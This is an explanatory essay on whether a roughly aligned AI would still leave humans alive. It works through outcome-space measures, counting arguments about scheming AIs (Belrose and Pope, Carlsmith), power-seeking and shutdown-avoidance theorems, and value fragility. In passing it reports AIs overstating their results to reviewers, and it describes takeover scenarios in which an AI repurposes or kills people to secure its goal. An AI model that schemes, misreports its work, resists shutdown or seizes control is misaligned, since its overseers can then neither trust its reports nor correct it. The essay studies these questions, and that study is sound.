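# Is human survival a wide target for imperfectly aligned AI? Arguments from the volume of outcome space

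## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. One disagreement within it is about precision. Suppose developers build an AI powerful enough to decide what happens to the world, and its values match human values only roughly. People might then lose everything, or they might end up in a future that is disappointing but livable. Some people expect the livable future, on the ground that the world can go wrong in a great many ways and still have people in it. Their argument has three premises:

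1. Futures in which humans are alive take up far more room, among all possible futures, than futures in which humans flourish.
2. Developers can aim an AI at human values at least roughly.
3. A rough aim at a large region usually hits it.

The argument holds that an AI with slightly wrong values would miss the best futures but bring about one of the many others in which people go on living. Similarly, a dart player who aims at the bullseye and misses usually still hits the board, partly because the board is big and partly because the bullseye is in the middle of it. Critics answer that a capable AI steers toward particular futures, so the chance that people survive by luck depends little on how many possible futures include survival.

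### The vocabulary, with a wedding dinner as the example

Both sides lean on a handful of terms, and a couple who hire a caterer for their wedding can illustrate all of them.

*Outcome space* is the set of all futures under consideration, each counted as one point. For the couple, it is every dinner that could be served, including the ones nobody would want. A *measure* is a rule that assigns sizes to parts of the outcome space, and claims such as "most dinners are edible" or "most futures contain people" have no meaning without one. The couple could measure the bad dinners by counting all the bad menus in the world or by asking how often this caterer serves one, and the two answers could be very different.

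*Survival* means that living humans continue to exist, whatever their freedom or quality of life. *Flourishing* means a future that achieves most of what humans value, not only their continued existence. The *acceptable region* contains the futures that a given person would count as good enough. People have different thresholds for this, so anyone who calls a future acceptable has to state theirs.

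An *aim error* is the difference between the values developers intend an AI to have and the values it ends up with. For example, the couple want a warm evening, but the caterer thinks they want an impressive one. A *proxy* is an imperfect stand-in for human values that an AI optimizes instead. The caterer might judge each dish by how it photographs. This works tolerably well as long as she doesn't try too hard to make the food photogenic, because food that looks good is usually good. *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay on the theory behind alignment, gives almost the same example. Cooks who work hard at appearance produce a burger or a milkshake arranged like a bouquet, which is awkward to eat and tastes mediocre. The essay treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a proxy stops being a good one once someone makes it the target.

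An *optimizer* is a system that makes futures scoring high on its own values more likely. The caterer is a small example. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly an optimizer shifts probability toward its highest-scoring futures. It is low if the caterer picks the prettier of two salads, and high if she searches ten thousand recipes for the most photogenic one and cares about nothing else. *Value fragility* is the claim that optimizing strongly for slightly wrong values produces a future worth little by the right values. A couple who believed this about catering would expect the dinner chosen from ten thousand recipes to be close to inedible, even if the caterer's taste differed only a little from theirs.

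### How much larger, and does it surround the target?

Part of the claim about size is true by logic alone. Any flourishing future with humans in it is also a future with humans in it. Call the set of such futures H and the set of all survival futures S. Then H is a subset of S, and every measure μ gives a subset a size no greater than that of the whole:

μ(H) ≤ μ(S)

This requires no knowledge of AI, and it shows correspondingly little. Logic alone allows the two sizes to be equal, but the optimist needs S to be *much* larger, which is an empirical claim.

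The best support for it comes from work on how hard flourishing is to reach. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) define a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they set at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They ask what share of futures would pass that mark if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best ones. They weight each future by its likelihood, which gives them an explicit measure, and conclude that only a narrow range would pass. Even a world with a hundred billion happy, free people at a time, no war, and nature restored might fall far short. It could stay small when a galaxy of good lives was possible, or it could treat digital minds as property when those minds had moral claims.

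Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of a future's value as a product of many factors, which makes the target small. For example, a future that scores 90 percent on each of ten factors keeps about 35 percent of the available value, well under half.

Two things limit what the optimist can take from this. The standard for flourishing is severe, and a person who would call that world of a hundred billion people flourishing will find the gap between flourishing and survival much smaller. Also, Moorhouse and MacAskill use "Surviving" for the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value, so a world of living but wretched humans might not count as survival in their sense. Their essay is evidence that flourishing is a narrow target, but it doesn't estimate how wide a target bare survival is.

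Some futures might also flourish without any biological humans, so the flourishing region may not lie entirely inside the survival region. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay by the same two authors, describes a future in which some people remain basically human while others enhance themselves into "post-humans" or upload their minds to computers and then modify them. If everyone eventually took one of the latter routes and the results were wonderful, the future would flourish with no living humans in it. Such futures lie outside S, and the inequality above does not apply to them. Widening "human" to cover uploads and descendants would change the survival region, so any claim about its size would need a new argument.

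Even if S is enormous, the dart analogy also requires the bullseye to be in the middle of the board, and this is where the analogy is weakest. An aim error is a difference between two sets of *values*, whereas the survival region is a set of *futures*. Let v* be the values developers intend, v the values the AI ends up with, and f(v) the future that an AI with values v brings about. The optimist needs f(v) to fall inside S whenever v is close to v*. A large S makes this easier to believe but doesn't imply it, because a small change in v might move f(v) a very long way.

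Even "close" is hard to define. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that alignment has no single scale running from bad to good. Acting nicely 95 percent of the time does not make an AI 95 percent nice, because it might be acting that way for many different reasons.

### Can developers aim even roughly?

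People who work with current AI systems disagree about how well aligned they are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes most current large language models as pretty well aligned, with some issues. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes the opposite view. It reports that AIs sometimes write up their work so persuasively that reviewers credit them with results they never got, occasionally even when the reviewers were told to look for that kind of cheating. Much as with the photogenic dinner, runs in which the AI cheats and overstates its work look better but accomplish less.

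The two accounts are compatible. A model can be decent in most conversations and still have learned to seek a reviewer's approval where its developers wanted finished work, which would be a rough aim with a visible aim error. It is harder to know what such evidence implies about a far more powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can infer fairly little from it, because a much more capable AI would have options that no training environment offered, and values that produced kind behavior among the old options might favor something else among the new ones. This is a reason to doubt extrapolations from both good and bad conduct.

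### The reply in two steps

The main reply to the optimist grants, at least for the sake of argument, that the survival region is large. It then goes:

1. A capable optimizer brings about the outcome that ranks highest by its own values, out of those it can reach.
2. That outcome probably lies outside the survival region.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend both steps. They argue that people will flourish after an AI has reshaped the world only if flourishing people are part of its "most preferred reachable outcome", and that for the overwhelming majority of goals, such people are not the most efficient way to achieve them. They think even a "terrarium", in which the AI keeps a few happy humans and takes the rest of the universe for itself, is a narrow and unlikely result.

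The reply needs both steps. If an AI reaches its own best outcome and that outcome includes living people, its power protects them, and more optimization pressure makes their survival more secure. If its best outcome has no people in it but rivals, laws or its own limits keep the AI from reaching it, a range of futures remains possible and the size of the survival region matters again. An optimist can therefore attack the reply at either step. A pessimist who has shown only that AIs will be powerful, or only that their values will be strange, hasn't yet shown that people die.

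An AI with a modest goal might still kill everyone. Developers could give up on utopia and aim directly at the large region by building an AI that only stops anyone from creating a superintelligence. The intention would be for life to go on much as before, which plenty of people would call acceptable. But the surest way to prevent superintelligence might be to leave nobody alive who could build one. A huge set of livable futures would satisfy the goal, but an optimizer has no reason to choose one of them if an unlivable future satisfies it slightly better.

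A small target isn't necessarily hard to hit, either. Forethought's essay points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, and very few genomes code for working wings, yet aircraft and birds are common because engineers and natural selection homed in on those targets. The outcome depends on what the optimizer is searching for, so it can also miss a very large target.

### From fragile value to bare survival

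Much of this dispute goes back to Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which holds that any future without a detailed inheritance from human morals will contain "almost nothing of worth". Yudkowsky was arguing against people who are content to let the future go its own way because they expect something strange and wonderful to turn up. He had no objection to strangeness as such, and wrote that a galactic civilization of beings nothing like him is what the future looks like if things go right. His examples are minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one piece of it, such as boredom, and the futures they create are dull or hollow. Whether anyone is alive in those futures is a separate question from what they are worth, so a reader could accept the whole essay and still wonder whether an AI with nearly right values would at least leave people alive.

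That later question comes up in the comments on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, a post that asks whether a future without extinction would by default be closer to utopia or to dystopia. One commenter pictures alignment as a tiny target surrounded by a zone of "almost-alignment", where the AI is aligned enough to keep people alive but locks them out of some important part of what they value. In the commenter's view, missing even one or two such parts is enough to make life bad. The commenter found this picture frightening, although optimists also describe a small target inside a wider zone where humans survive.

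Another participant in the same discussion doubts that there is much of a ring at all. Failed attempts at alignment, on this view, typically go one of two ways. The AI may optimize a proxy, such as making its reward signal go on, and since it is fairly complicated to specify what a person is, the proxy won't be firmly tied to people and the result is a universe without them. Or training may accidentally produce an optimizer inside the AI with alien goals of its own, which ends the same way. The participant then turns to probabilities. Let A stand for successful alignment, M for misalignment and S for human survival. If successful alignment guarantees survival, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a world with surviving humans is a misaligned one:

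P(M | S) = P(S | M) · P(M) / [P(S | M) · P(M) + P(A)]

The disagreement is about how likely alignment is to succeed and how often people survive if it fails, as some invented numbers show. If alignment has a 30 percent chance of success and only 5 percent of failures leave people alive, then about 10 percent of surviving worlds are misaligned, and survivors can mostly expect a good future. If alignment has a 1 percent chance and 30 percent of failures leave people alive, about 97 percent of surviving worlds are misaligned, so nearly all survivors are inside the ring. A reply in the thread takes roughly the second position, that full alignment is extremely unlikely and there is quite a lot of room for partial misalignment that doesn't kill everyone. Nobody in the exchange offers a way to measure that room. Another comment suggests it may also shrink with time, because humans would be a burden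 in a ruthless competition among AIs and would be eliminated unless something constrained the AIs from letting humanity die out.

Not everything in the ring is better than extinction. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, argues that many near misses could produce much more suffering than a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A paperclip maximizer would have little reason to create creatures that resemble us. An AI that had almost learned human values might create a great many of them but be wrong about how they ought to live. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously will exclude part of the survival region from the acceptable region.

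## What counting possible futures can and cannot show

Whether most possible futures contain people depends on what counts as a possible future. Two measures that seem reasonable at first lead to opposite conclusions.

If the outcome space is every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms, and each arrangement counts once, human survival takes up almost none of it. Nearly all the arrangements are rock, gas and sludge. Human bodies run on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Each position in a chain can hold any of 20 kinds, so even a short chain of 100 has about 10^130 possible versions, and very few of them do anything useful. A future with people in it needs a huge number of working proteins, as well as food and a breathable atmosphere.

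Now suppose that each point in the outcome space is today's world with a modest change, such as more rain next March, a different party winning an election, or copper doubling in price. Hardly any such change would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive today, so humans survive in nearly every future counted this way.

The inequality μ(H) ≤ μ(S) holds on both measures, but it doesn't show that S is large. S can be much larger than H and still be so small that a poorly aimed attempt would miss both.

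Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that creationists often use the first kind of count. They work out how many sequences a protein or a stretch of DNA could have, argue that only a tiny fraction function, and conclude that nothing could have found the working ones at random. As with the genomes for wings, the argument fails because natural selection doesn't draw at random. The count of modest changes has the opposite weakness, because it suits a world that AI alters only a little. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about whether a powerful AI would change the world so little.

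### Equal odds for everything

Someone with no idea what determines the future might treat all possible futures as equally likely. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give alternatives equal probabilities if we know of no reason to favor one over another. It works well in simple cases. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you know nothing else, your chance of choosing the right door is 1/3.

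Counting possibilities works much less well when there are several natural ways to describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. What is the chance that a cube's side is no longer than half a foot?

- If every side length L is equally likely, the chance is 1/2.
- A cube with a side of half a foot has faces of 1/4 of a square foot. If every face area between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance is 1/4.
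- The same cube has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot. If every volume between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

These are the same cubes each time. The answers conflict because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, which crowds the cubes toward the low end. Let A = L² be the area of a face. If L is uniform, then

P(A ≤ a) = P(L ≤ √a) = √a

If area were also uniformly distributed, this would equal a. Anyone who considers all lengths equally likely must therefore consider small areas more likely than large ones.

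The same thing happens with aim errors. Suppose an AI's aim error is at most 1, and people survive if it is at most 1/2. Someone who treats all sizes of error as equally likely will give survival a 50 percent chance. Someone else might picture the AI's values as a point in a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1 around the intended values, and treat equal volumes as equally likely. The inner ball of radius 1/2, where people survive, has (1/2)^100 of the volume, so this person will put the chance of survival at about 1 in 10^30. Their estimates differ only because they treat different things as equally likely, since they agree about which AIs would leave people alive.

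The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring that equivalent versions of a problem get the same probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this sometimes leaves exactly one answer. But applying the requirement means knowing which redescriptions leave the problem unchanged, which is much harder to know for the future of a planet than for three doors.

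*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) applies this point to AI through a similar puzzle about choosing a random chord of a circle, where three methods of choosing give the same event probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. Its author thinks "random" has no meaning until we know something about how the sampling works, and distrusts confident predictions of AI motives, whether hopeful or gloomy. One commenter objected that the ambiguity doesn't help much, because friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals unless somebody builds very specific information into the measure. The author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave legs as a counterexample, since few possible genomes produce legs but many animals have them.

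Arguments from not knowing also have limits, and the author and the commenter ended up with fairly close views. The author accepted that counts provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how people actually train AIs. The commenter said that almost all the work is in figuring out how the details of training change the starting odds. Training on an enormous amount of human writing does put very specific information into an AI, but counting goals cannot settle whether it is the right information.

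### Belrose and Pope's objection

The best-known attack on this kind of reasoning, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), is aimed at pessimists. It discusses *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it waits for a chance to pursue its own. In a long report on the subject, Joe Carlsmith had described an argument that training will probably produce schemers. According to this argument, an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any goal, because almost any goal gives it a reason to cooperate for now. There are therefore "more" schemers, and other things equal we should expect to get one.

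Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A neural network that has learned something general must compute a fairly specific function, while one that has only memorized its training examples can give any output on other inputs. There are therefore "more" memorizers, so training should nearly always produce one.

Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 sample problems, even though almost all the functions that fit those samples get most other problems wrong. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get all the samples right. The share of these that also get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate.

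Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for failing on unseen examples, and got networks that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance elsewhere. These bad networks often had internal settings similar to those of good ones, but ordinary training avoided them and produced a network with 98.5 percent accuracy on unseen data.

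So the number of bad possibilities, even nearby ones, can be a very poor guide to what training produces. Belrose and Pope also put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their parody of the counting argument doesn't justify that much confidence, because refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it without giving a reason to rule it out. They briefly offer some evidence against scheming, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little.

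### What the critics said

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave the most technical reply in the Alignment Forum discussion of the essay. He thinks the parody fails because it counts functions instead of programs. Many different programs compute the same function, and simple functions have far more of them because a short program leaves more room for code that doesn't affect the output.

Another commenter pictured a network as a one-megabyte file, or about 8 million bits. If a table of memorized answers fills half the file, the other 4 million bits can be anything, which allows 2^4,000,000 files. If a general rule takes up only a thousand bytes, nearly 8 million bits can be anything, which allows about 2^7,992,000. Counted this way, files with the general rule vastly outnumber files with the table, as the experiments would lead us to expect.

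This is a good reply to the claim that every counting argument predicts memorization. It also implies that a count is only as good as the measure it uses. Hubinger's measure favors simple programs, so the dispute is now about whether real training favors them too and whether schemers are simple. He said he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks.

Other critics thought Belrose and Pope had attacked a position that few people hold. Carlsmith had explained the strict version of the argument without endorsing it. He preferred a "hazy" version, which says that there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. One participant doubted that any serious earlier argument had assumed equal odds for all goals, since proponents usually talked about complexity. Belrose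 and Pope answered that the hazy version also applies indifference reasoning, to an ill-defined set of "ways", and that people once found a hazy argument for memorization just as persuasive.

A critic in the same discussion also responded to their remark that deep learning is strongly biased toward generalizing the way humans want, arguing that the bias has nothing to do with human wishes. On this view, when a network generalizes badly, its developers guess what was missing from the data, add it and train again, so they have already corrected the systems that reach customers. An experiment mentioned in later comments on the essay fits this description. An agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. This result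 is encouraging when developers can see the error and try again, but much less so when an AI's first serious error is irreversible.

### The same objection, pointed at optimists

This objection also applies to the optimists' argument for survival, which, like the argument for schemers, needs a reason to think that the more numerous kind of outcome is also more likely.

The optimist is worse off in one respect, because counting futures directly applies indifference to outcomes rather than to what explains them. Belrose and Pope discuss a suggestion by the philosopher Michael Huemer that if one variable explains another, we should apply indifference only to the explanatory one. They don't accept even this limited version of the principle of indifference, but it is among the more promising ways to save the principle. An AI's values and abilities help to explain which future comes about. Under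 Huemer's rule, we would therefore spread our probabilities over whatever produces those values and abilities, and then work out which futures follow.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how easily a count of possible outcomes can be reversed by describing them differently. He examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that seek rewards. If we shuffle the rewards an agent attaches to different states of the world among those states in every possible way, then under most of the shuffles, roughly speaking, the agent does better by keeping its options open than by letting someone switch it off. This is because being switched off is a single state that leads nowhere else, while staying on leads to several.

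Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can wander among but never leave, and where it only does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most shuffles favor going there, which turns the frightening result into a reassuring one. Someone could object that the sheep-counting states are too alike to count separately. Thorstad is sympathetic, but points out that this objection abandons the way of counting that produced the frightening result.

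An optimist can also build a Dreamland by counting every combination of what eight billion people might eat for breakfast as a separate future. This makes the survival region enormous without making anyone safer.

Thorstad also imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, each extra crime would add more ways of shuffling his values that would make him a criminal, but would hardly raise the chance that he commits a crime. Likewise, if an AI wants something incompatible with people, having a billion ways to spare them doesn't make it more likely to choose one.

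### A target in two dimensions and in a hundred

The dart analogy avoids some of these problems because it comes with a measure. The player aims at the center and misses by a random amount, so we can calculate how much a bigger target helps.

Suppose the error on each axis follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of the errors on any one axis are then smaller than 1. On a flat board, the chance of landing within a distance r of the center is

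P = 1 − e^(−r²/2)

A disc of radius 0.1 gets 0.5 percent of the darts, and a disc of radius 2 gets about 86 percent. If the small disc represents flourishing and the large one represents survival, this is the case the optimist has in mind. The player almost never gets the best result but usually gets an acceptable one, provided that human survival is enough to count as acceptable.

But an AI's values can be wrong in more than two ways. Suppose there are 100 axes, with the same error on each. A ball of radius 5 then has 10^100 times the volume of a ball of radius 0.5, because multiplying the radius by 10 multiplies the volume by 10 for each dimension.

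| Dimensions | Radius of target | Chance of hitting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.5 | about 2 in 10^110 |
| 100 | 5 | about 1 in 900 trillion |
| 100 | 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 12 | 99.7% |

A dart is about 10^95 times as likely to land in the ball of radius 5 as in the ball of radius 0.5, but in practice it never lands in either. The squared distance from the center is the sum of 100 squared errors, each of which averages 1, so the sum is usually near 100 and the distance near 10. To land within 5, the player would have to be about twice as accurate as usual across all 100 axes taken together, and small errors on some axes almost never make up for ordinary errors on the rest.

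The chance of a hit depends on how the radius compares with the typical miss. Increasing the radius from 5 to 12 makes a hit almost certain, though it multiplies the volume by only 10^38, while increasing it from 0.5 to 5 multiplies the volume by 10^100 and still leaves almost no chance of a hit. Better aim would work just as well as a larger radius. If the player cut the standard deviation on each axis from 1 to 0.4, the typical miss would be about 4, and the ball of radius 5 would catch more than 99.9 percent of the darts.

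So the optimist can't conclude that a much larger target will usually be hit, and the pessimist can't conclude that it will almost never be hit, without knowing how large the errors are. Both also treat the outcome like the result of a throw, whereas a capable agent chooses among outcomes, and the share of safe outcomes among those it would choose could be very different from the share among all possible outcomes.

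### The argument at its best

A better version of the optimist's argument, which doesn't require a ball, is that survival may depend on only a few features of the world. An AI could get music, politics, architecture and the ownership of the galaxies badly wrong, and people could still survive.

Suppose the 100 axes and the errors stay the same, and a feature counts as safe if the AI lands within 2 standard deviations of what its developers intended. Each feature then has about a 95.4 percent chance of being safe. If the errors are independent and survival needs only 3 safe features, the chance of survival is 0.954³, or about 87 percent, however large the errors on the other 97. If flourishing needs all 100, its chance is 0.954^100, or about 1 percent. The total miss is still about 10, but most of it is on features that survival doesn't depend on.

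This argument is serious because it explains how the same rough aim could usually keep people alive but almost never give them a wonderful future. It also fits the idea that value behaves like a product of many factors, and it turns the question into how many things survival needs, which we can at least think about.

An obvious list would include air, temperature, food and not being repurposed, meaning that the AI doesn't use people's bodies, or the land and materials they depend on, for something else. With these four features, the chance is about 83 percent. But "air" includes enough oxygen, not too much carbon dioxide, a tolerable pressure and no poisons. "Food" includes water, soil, sunlight, many nutrients and some way of getting them to people. If we kept dividing features like this, we could turn four into 100 and lower the chance to 1 percent. This is the cube factory problem again,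 since we have changed only how finely we describe the world.

The right count depends on how much of the Earth the AI changes, because a single planet now supplies all of these things together. An AI that leaves most of the Earth as it found it will also leave the oxygen, the soil and the rain, without needing to know what each is for. The errors are then far from independent, so a long list of requirements behaves like a short one, and the count of 3 is suitable. An AI that rebuilds nearly all of the Earth's surface for its own purposes has to put back each thing people need, and forgetting one may be enough to kill them, so the count of 100 fits that case better.

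Whether a tolerance is wide also depends on the amount of variation it is compared with. If each of the 100 features can safely drift by up to 3 standard deviations instead of 2, the chance that all of them stay safe rises from 1 percent to about 76 percent. People live in both Siberia and the Sahara, so the range of temperatures they can stand is wide compared with a normal change in the weather. But it is very narrow compared with the range across planets, since the surface of Venus is at about 460°C.

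The errors may also lean in one direction. For example, heavy industry gives off heat, so an AI that builds a lot of it will raise temperatures. If the errors in just one of the three features in the optimist's example average 3 standard deviations in one direction, the chance of survival falls from 87 percent to about 14 percent.

A bell curve around the developers' intentions may be a poor model for one condition on the list, not being repurposed. An AI might spoil the air or the climate as a side effect of doing something else, but whether it takes people's land and materials depends on its goals and on what else it could use. The chance of survival also can't be higher than the chance that people avoid being repurposed, even if the air and climate stay livable.

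### Should developers aim for the largest target?

If a larger target is easier to hit, developers might do better to aim for any acceptable future than for the best one. *Minimum Viable Alignment*, a short post that asks for the largest possible target for an aligned AI, proposes aiming at all the futures that people could live with. Its examples include malicious software that disables every new computer, a mostly inactive AI that does nothing except prevent a superintelligence, and an AI that keeps trying to use up the world's computing power. The post's threshold of "anything we could live with" is lower than many people's, since it allows a world where no new computer works and hospitals would struggle.

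The main objection in the comments, covered in the previous section, is that an AI built only to prevent superintelligence might kill everyone to make sure none is built. The commenter who raised it expects any such AI to seek power, improve itself and then impose its goal everywhere, even if the goal is mundane. The post's author agreed that a larger target does not stop an AI from seeking power, and claimed only that relaxing the constraints might make alignment slightly easier.

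Survival may not be much easier to hit than flourishing, even if it is a far larger target. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, an essay mainly about who should know how dangerous AI is, measures difficulty by how many bits of human preference developers must get into an AI. One bit is enough to choose between two equal halves of the possibilities. The author thinks a perfect world would take many thousands of bits. On that scale, a target 10^100 times as large needs only about 332 fewer bits, so if flourishing took 10,000 bits, survival would still take about 9,668.

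The essay's example is an AI whose only task is to make one strawberry without causing a disaster. The essay argues that this is a much bigger request than it seems, because the AI must know what counts as a real strawberry and know not to murder people over it. Developers who could convey all that could probably just ask for a utopia. The essay also warns that an AI that can do narrow tasks safely, but can't tell a utopia from a hell, might help people build a lasting tyranny, which its author considers worse than extinction.

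Part of this reasoning depends on counting, because the essay assumes that developers using current training methods are essentially sampling an AI's preferences at random. Belrose and Pope attack this kind of assumption. The step from strawberries to utopia is also too quick. Most drivers know not to run over pedestrians, but very few could say what would make those pedestrians' lives go well. If an AI can learn not to kill people without learning what makes their lives go well, the larger target is easier to hit. But it would have to learn this well enough to reject every strange and efficient way of making a strawberry, or of preventing a superintelligence, that would kill people.

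## What is left when one human value is missing

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines minds that each lack one human value. He asks whether the futures these minds create are worth anything. We can also ask whether any humans are still alive in those futures and whether people today would accept them.

### A mind that never gets bored

Suppose an AI has almost all human values but doesn't mind repetition. Yudkowsky thinks it would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.

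Some invented numbers show why. Say the best possible afternoon is worth 100 points and the second-best is worth 99, and people get half as much out of each repeat as they did the time before. They would enjoy the best afternoon once and then try the other. An AI without boredom scores every repeat at the full 100, which beats 99, so it never moves on. By human standards its whole future is worth

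100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + …

which never passes 200, however long the future lasts. A million different afternoons worth at least 90 points each would have come to at least 90 million.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not get bored. It has to explore, since it can't find the best option without trying several, but once it has searched enough, it does better by sticking with the best thing it has found. Wanting novelty for its own sake is, on his account, a quirk that evolution happened to give humans. The AI has no reason to adopt the quirk either, because a bored AI would replay the afternoon less often, which would be a loss by its current values.

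Whether anyone is alive in this future depends on who experiences the repeated afternoon. Yudkowsky describes only the mind itself replaying it and mentions no humans. If the AI has the experience itself or runs it as a program, keeping human bodies would waste material. If its values require humans to have the experience, billions of people could be alive and well in a future he considers nearly worthless.

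Not everyone shares his verdict. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith reports that various friends of his are fine with repeating the best experiences forever, although he admits that his social circle is unusual.

### A mind that only wants the feelings

Another mind Yudkowsky imagines knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that those feelings should be about something real. It feels as though it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when it has done none of these things. He says it has become "its own experience machine", a reference to a philosophical thought experiment about a device that would give you any experiences you liked while your body lay in a tank.

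In Carlsmith's retelling of the case, the AI puts people into experience machines. Yudkowsky's version doesn't need any people, so this small change matters a great deal for survival. Everyone in Carlsmith's version could be healthy, long-lived and happier than anyone is now, with only the outside world missing. His version separates survival from flourishing more clearly than any of the other cases.

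Most people would probably refuse to enter an experience machine. In 2020, about 77 percent of the professional philosophers who answered a question about experience machines said they would stay out or leaned that way, and 13 percent would go in. They were deciding only for themselves, and presumably even fewer would want an AI to force everyone in. The people inside would not object, though, because they would not know they were in a machine.

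So we have to ask people whether a future is acceptable before the AI can change or deceive them. If their satisfaction afterwards were enough, an AI could make any future count as acceptable by changing the people in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that future people could even engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances".

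### A mind that doesn't value experience

The last of the three minds has every human value except the value of conscious experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him to some extent, but he thinks a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist.

If an AI puts no value on conscious experience, human survival and flourishing usually disappear together. Such an AI has no reason to keep conscious beings to make discoveries if unconscious machines can make the same ones with fewer resources. The exception is a warehouse of permanently unconscious human bodies, each with a heartbeat. It would contain living humans by a purely biological definition, but almost nobody would accept it as a future for humanity.

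| What the AI's values lack | Who has the experiences | Are humans alive? | Would people today accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | The AI or its programs | No | Very few |
| Boredom | Humans reliving one afternoon | Yes | Probably few |
| Contact with reality | The AI or its programs | No | Very few |
| Contact with reality | Humans in experience machines | Yes | A minority |
| Consciousness | Nobody | Only if unconscious bodies count | Almost nobody |

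### Which omissions kill people?

The table shows that we often can't tell whether people survive just from knowing which value is missing. We also need to know whether the AI's other values refer to human beings.

The optimist can fairly point out that a mind with all human values except boredom would still object to killing people, so we might expect it to leave them alive. Yudkowsky himself writes that only some losses destroy all the value in the future, and presumably fewer would cause human extinction.

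One easily found item on that list is attachment to the particular people who are alive now. An AI that shared every other human value might replace them with beings who are wiser, kinder and happier and who use less energy. Everyone alive today would be dead, but this future could still flourish by many people's standards, because it would have novelty, real friendships and plenty of consciousness.

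Yudkowsky no longer puts much weight on any of these near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he says that current technology is too poor for developers to get so close. He expects an AI whose values look roughly right on its training data but whose favorite outcome outside that data is nowhere near what the developers hoped for, rather than one that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not music or freedom. If he is right, the thought experiments describe unusually lucky failures, and survival in some of them is weak evidence about survival in general.

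### Missing is different from slightly wrong

Each of the three minds lacks a value completely. Carlsmith relays Katja Grace's objection that these are very specific ways of being slightly different from humans.

In the afternoons example, suppose the AI gets bored much less than people do, so that each repeat is worth 90 percent as much to it as the time before, instead of 50 percent. After one round of the best afternoon, a repeat is worth 90 points to the AI and the second-best afternoon is worth 99. The AI therefore moves on right away, and it tries every afternoon worth more than 90 points before it repeats any of them. People would find the resulting future nearly as varied as the one they would choose themselves, even though the AI has far too little boredom. If it had none, the future it created would be worth 200 points to people.

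Even weak boredom eventually changes what an AI does, because boredom grows with each repetition. Weakening other values can do more harm. An AI that cares a little about people and a lot about paperclips, and never tires of paperclips, might use all its resources to make them.

Yudkowsky has also claimed more broadly that if we start with an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and mutate it, the value of the result falls rapidly. This claim covers many more kinds of error than the three thought experiments do, so it needs its own argument.

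### What value fragility does and doesn't claim

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, describes value fragility as the claim that if any two agents' values differ slightly, we should expect by default that a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will be quite low in value by the other's.

He first defines this using "values-on-reflection", the values an agent would settle on after thinking them through under good conditions. He then suggests it might be better to leave reflection out. If an AI fills the universe with paperclips, it makes little difference that it would have preferred staples after more thought.

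Neither version says whether the future contains living humans.

Carlsmith separates value fragility from the question of whether different minds would *converge*, meaning that they would end up with the same values if they thought for long enough. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about how much animals matter, but would converge after a few centuries of honest discussion. Value fragility could still be true, because two people who finished those centuries with slightly different values might each find the other's ideal future worthless. Values could also fail to converge without being fragile. Ann and Ben might never quite agree and still be delighted with each other's ideal futures.

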